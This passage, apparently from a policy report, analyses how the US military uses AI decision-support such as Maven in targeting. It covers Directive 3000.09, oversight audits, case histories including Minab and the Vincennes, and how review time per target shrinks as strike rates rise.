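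"Feasible" means roughly what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The standard sets no minimum time for a check. Software may raise it, because a commander can hardly call it impractical to look at a recent image that Maven can bring up in seconds. But commanders also help create the circumstances. A headquarters that schedules 1,000 strikes for one day leaves less time for each check than one that schedules 300, and the standard does not settle how far a shortage of time excuses a commander whose schedule caused it.

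Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but puts no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser at the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A commander who trusted a detector in the jungle after reading that it had failed there would have trouble showing that this was reasonable.

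### Directive 3000.09 and software that only advises

The Pentagon's main rule on human control, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this phrase from the 2012 version, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for missing the chance to clarify it. CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been significant.

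Some vagueness is defensible, because a crew with a minute to stop a missile cannot exercise the same judgment as a staff that picks a target building a week ahead. But if a word is loose enough to cover both, superiors have little basis for telling either group that it exercised too little judgment.

The rules that accompany the phrase are more specific. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The display must make clear to trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment later change so much that it falls outside that approval. Supervised systems that protect a base or ship from sudden attack by missiles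 or other equipment are exempt from the senior review. This exemption probably covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do.

Most headquarters software appears to fall outside the directive, which excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks targets on a map does not fire a weapon. The military could therefore move Maven's detectors from Afghanistan to the Philippines without the senior review that an autonomous weapon might need for the same move. The boundary is becoming harder to draw, since parts of Palantir's platform can connect a sensor to a weapon automatically once an operator approves. A lawyer could argue that the sensor, software and launcher then form one weapon system.

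Softer rules do cover advisory software. The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles of 2020 call for well-defined uses, testing within those uses and auditable data sources. A 2021 memo added six tenets on matters such as oversight and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a congressional review of how the Pentagon applies them, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo rather than a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

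International talks have a similar gap. In a submission to the United Nations, researchers at the Asser Institute and elsewhere note that the UN's expert group deals only with lethal autonomous weapons, although armed forces increasingly use decision-support systems in targeting.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) seeks bans on autonomous weapons whose effects operators cannot predict and on those that target people, but not on all autonomous weapons, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. In its submission to the UN, the ICRC accepts that decision-support systems may reduce civilian harm if people design and use them properly, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and answer for that decision. That duty applies to a staff officer working from a target list as well as to a weapon's operator, and the officer could not meet it by pointing out that Maven had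 drawn no blue outline around a building.

### Speed as policy

In the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), meanwhile, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and AI agents that support work from campaign planning to the strike itself. The memo never mentions human judgment, and it lets a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" waive requirements that are not in statute. Its list of barriers includes testing and certification.

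Slow adoption also has drawbacks. Officers found Donovan's faults in 2025 and had no way to get them fixed, and the strategy's requirement for feedback within days would have helped them. But a 30-day schedule makes test results go out of date faster. If a new model arrives every month and a staff needs two weeks to learn how it fails, the staff will spend almost half its time with a model it does not yet know. Project leaders must report on deployment speed every month. Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", which could include errors, but he did not say they should.

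The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the softer rules in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 AI uses across the Pentagon as of February, and its auditors asked about ten of them. Officials for six had identified risks in operational use. KJZZ reports that for four, officials said the requirements did not align with the tenets, and for three, they did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten selected projects cannot show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The risks identified in six projects may also reflect careful teams looking for them. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because Maven's detectors got worse with the weather and soldiers had to notice it.

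The office that should help such teams is small. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts in February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The responsible AI working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and act on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. It had done neither by October 22. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganization.

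The inspector general's review, dated May 13, 2026, concerns civilian harm, not AI. It examines a 2022 plan of 133 actions under 11 objectives. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of them. That month, two senior officials proposed cutting or ending the programme, and parts of the Pentagon stopped work on it, although the secretary had not announced a decision 14 months later. None of the 11 objectives was complete when the plan's final year ended in September 2025.

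The Army stopped funding a shared platform for recording civilian harm and the instructors who trained red teams, which are independent groups that challenge a plan. Under the 2022 plan, one purpose of red teams was to prevent misidentification of targets. The Pentagon was therefore cutting people trained to question targets while expanding its use of software that proposes more of them.

The DoD Office of Inspector General also found that commands needed common standards for positive identification and training on cognitive bias, partly because most had not carried out strikes recently. Military officials told the inspectors that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and takes staff away from normal duties, so these errors do military as well as humanitarian harm. The Joint Staff disputed several findings and maintained that the Pentagon still meets its legal duties. The inspectors replied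 that the Joint Staff had offered no new evidence.

### What an approval proves

Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that, under the department's reading of Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive itself is less strict, since it contains a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. But as a description of who gives the final order, Hegseth's statement fits what officials have said about Minab.

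Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, gave the main reply at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's September hearing. According to Oliverio, she argued that an approval button alone does not show that a person was in control. The semi-automatic Patriot engagements support her argument, because operators confirmed tracks that had been wrongly identified. Evidence of control would have to include what approvers could see, how long they had to decide and how often they refused.

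A bill that three House members introduced in July would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). An approval button might satisfy that clause. A stricter provision would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI. Even that might not have saved the school in Minab, because the false label came from an ordinary database, and a staff could have checked Maven's recommendation against that same record. A better rule would require a recent source that is independent of the first.

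### The cases side by side

The table sets out who did what in each case. The last column is partly a judgment, since nobody can rerun the events.

| Case | What moved to machines | What people still did | Where a senior officer could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corps targeting cell | Searching images, matching records, ranking weapons | Accepted or rejected detections, approved strikes | Restricting detectors to tested terrain, limiting the pace |
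| Brigade at Fort Polk | Listing tasks, sorting drone reports, drafting orders | Chose the plan at the map, corrected drafts | Deciding which work AI may not do, as the colonel did |
| Air Force sprints | Generating options within fixed limits | Prepared the data, judged the options | Checking how engineers turned the commander's intent into rules |
| War College games | Drafting plans, estimating movement times | Supplied documents, found the faults | Demanding a check of resources before anyone built on the draft |
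| Patriot in Kuwait | Classifying the aircraft as a missile | Decided to fire within about a minute | Tightening the classification rules, delaying duty until communications worked |
| USS Vincennes | Tracking the aircraft and measuring its altitude | Identified it, reported a descent, fired | Having a second person read the altitude |
| Gaza, on the officers' account | Scoring people, marking buildings, tracking homes | Confirmed that the target was a man, authorized strikes | Setting the threshold, the review time and the casualty limits |
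| Minab | Listing and ranking targets from existing records | Kept the records, reviewed and approved targets | Holding back old entries until someone had seen a current image |
| Staff of AI agents (proposed) | Planning and revising across all sections | Compare plans, question the agents | Writing the rules for when planning stops |

The amount of work moved to machines does not predict how badly a case ended. The decision aboard the Vincennes was among the least automated in the table, and 290 people died. In most rows, a senior officer's best opportunity to exercise judgment came before anyone looked at the particular target or draft. This pattern deserves some caution, because investigators and reporters look hardest at failures, and hindsight makes it easy to name an earlier precaution.

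Targeting and planning call for different kinds of senior attention. A target usually needs a yes-or-no decision, but a staff may face hundreds in a day, and nobody can reverse a strike. A brigade produces one order in about 23 hours, so its commander can read the important parts. The units that receive the order also check it, as when the company commander in Germany asked about the order of march. A launcher crew can't check a target this way, because it receives coordinates and can't see that they mark a soccer pitch. However, an image can often show that a target is wrong, while a plan can pass every factual check and still avoid a hard choice. Senior judgment therefore matters most in choosing a plan's purpose and main effort, and in deciding what the staff must verify about targets and how quickly.

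Exercises and wars also produce different evidence. At Fort Polk and Nellis, the organizers chose the problem, the network mostly worked, and errors such as a wrong travel time killed no one. Most accounts came from participants with an interest in success. The wartime evidence comes from inquiries, leaks and unnamed officers, and it concentrates on disasters. Neither gives an error rate for a headquarters at war. Exercises seldom reproduce the pressure for more targets that one Israeli officer described, so a staff that checks carefully in training may not do so in the first week of a campaign.

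### Before, during and after

**Before an operation**, a commander has the most time, and one decision affects every later case. The commander first sets the operation's purpose. Central Command's planners were preparing an overwhelming first day, which favoured a long target list. If the aim had been only to disable particular naval units, they would have had better grounds to leave out a doubtful building. The commander also sets thresholds, approves any later change to them, and uses the test results to decide where a detector's output may be treated only as a hint.

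Staffing and pace also require senior judgment, although commanders may not recognize them as decisions about AI. If a list grows from 200 targets to 1,000 and the number of reviewers stays the same, each review gets a fifth of the time, whether or not anyone chose that. A commander can instead set the minutes per target first and let that determine the length of the list.

**During an operation**, senior attention should go to the cases that the settings do not fit. Someone has to bring an exception to the commander, and the commander has to act on it. CNN's sources say this did not happen at Central Command. When sources disagree, someone with the authority to stop and look again has to know about it.

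A person also has to judge intent and possible deception. The ICRC warns that opponents may deceive AI systems or tamper with their data. The commander decides whether to risk scarce rockets on a possible decoy, because that choice depends on what the force will need tomorrow.

Refusal is the most direct use of senior judgment and perhaps the hardest under pressure. The captain of the Vincennes did hold fire once. A general can make refusal more normal by asking at each briefing which proposed targets the staff rejected and why. If the staff have rejected none for several days, either the proposed targets are unusually good or the reviewers have stopped checking them carefully.

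After a strike, assessors should check whether the target was what the file described, as well as whether the missile hit it. That requires information about civilians. The Intercept (2026) reports that the commander of the Iran war dismissed reports of civilian casualties in May and said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of certain strikes. The platform that the Army stopped funding would have given commands a standard place to record and compare incidents, though it would not have identified victims by itself.

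Records of the software's role also matter. Hehir writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026) that the department could not determine whether it had used AI in strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. If the department still cannot tell, nobody can compare how often strikes go wrong with and without AI.

If a senior officer has assigned someone to act on remarks like the analyst's about Minab, correcting the database can keep the same mistake off the next day's list, though it cannot help the people already killed.

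### The arithmetic of review time

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the time for each decision follows from the rate.

| Sign-offs an hour | Time for each, with one approver | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | One targeting officer's estimate without Maven |
| 80 | 45 seconds | The same officer's estimate with Maven |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | The XVIII Airborne Corps' goal for decisions, including dismissals |

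The corps did not propose that one officer make all 1,000 decisions. To give each decision two minutes, it would need 34 people approving in parallel, more than its whole targeting cell of about 20. Even at 45 seconds each, it would need 13. Few headquarters have that many senior officers free, so the authority to approve would have to move down to more junior ones.

Daily totals are harder to interpret without knowing how many people approve targets. Retired General Kurilla said that Central Command had built a system able to attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, Lyngaas reports. At 1,000 targets a day, a single approver on duty around the clock would have 86 seconds for each target, while ten on duty at all times would each have more than 14 minutes. A government that wants to show careful review should publish the number of approvers along with the number of targets.

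More computing power does not lengthen these intervals. The Cipher Brief describes human cognition as the limiting factor in AI-enabled war, citing Ukraine as its example. A commander can respond by approving each case, or by controlling the process through general rules and checks on samples of cases.

Case-by-case approval fits the structure of the law, which requires that each attack be verified and judged for whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. An individual review can also catch an error that occurs only once, such as a school labeled as a naval site, and afterward someone can explain why that building was on the list. These advantages all depend on time. An approver who has 3.6 seconds can read a name and a grid reference, so approval mainly serves to record who will be blamed.

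General settings let senior officers make decisions when they have time to think. A commander can spend a day on a threshold, ask for test results and hear objections. The choice then applies equally to the first target and the 900th, however tired the staff are by then. For missile defence, there may be no alternative. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, agreeing in advance which judgments must remain human. It treats automated air defence as the closest precedent, because people set the limits beforehand and the system acts only within them.

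Air defence, however, is a favourable example of control by settings, because the task is narrow and an incoming missile leaves no time for any other kind of control. A target list of buildings and people covers far more varied cases, and a bad setting causes the same mistake in all of them. The officers describe targeting in Gaza as controlled by settings, with almost no review of individual targets.

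Sampling can reveal a bad setting, but it is poor at finding a single bad target. If 30 targets on a hypothetical list of 1,000 are wrong, analysts who check a random 100 will find at least one error about 96 percent of the time. Finding one is a good reason to stop and examine the whole list. At 20 minutes each, the 100 checks take about 33 hours of work, or less than four hours if ten analysts share them. If only one target on the list is wrong, a sample of 100 will miss it nine times in ten.

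The odds of finding an error improve when analysts choose which targets to check. If 200 of the targets have old database entries and the one error is among them, checking 100 of those gives an even chance of finding it. Sampling also has to continue during the operation and test whether the targets are lawful, not just whether they have some link to the enemy.

The two methods work best on different targets. Tested settings and a short check by a trained officer may be all that is possible for a missile launcher that could drive away in ten minutes. A building will usually still be there tomorrow, so unless the attack depends on surprise, a commander has much less reason to accept a 45-second review.
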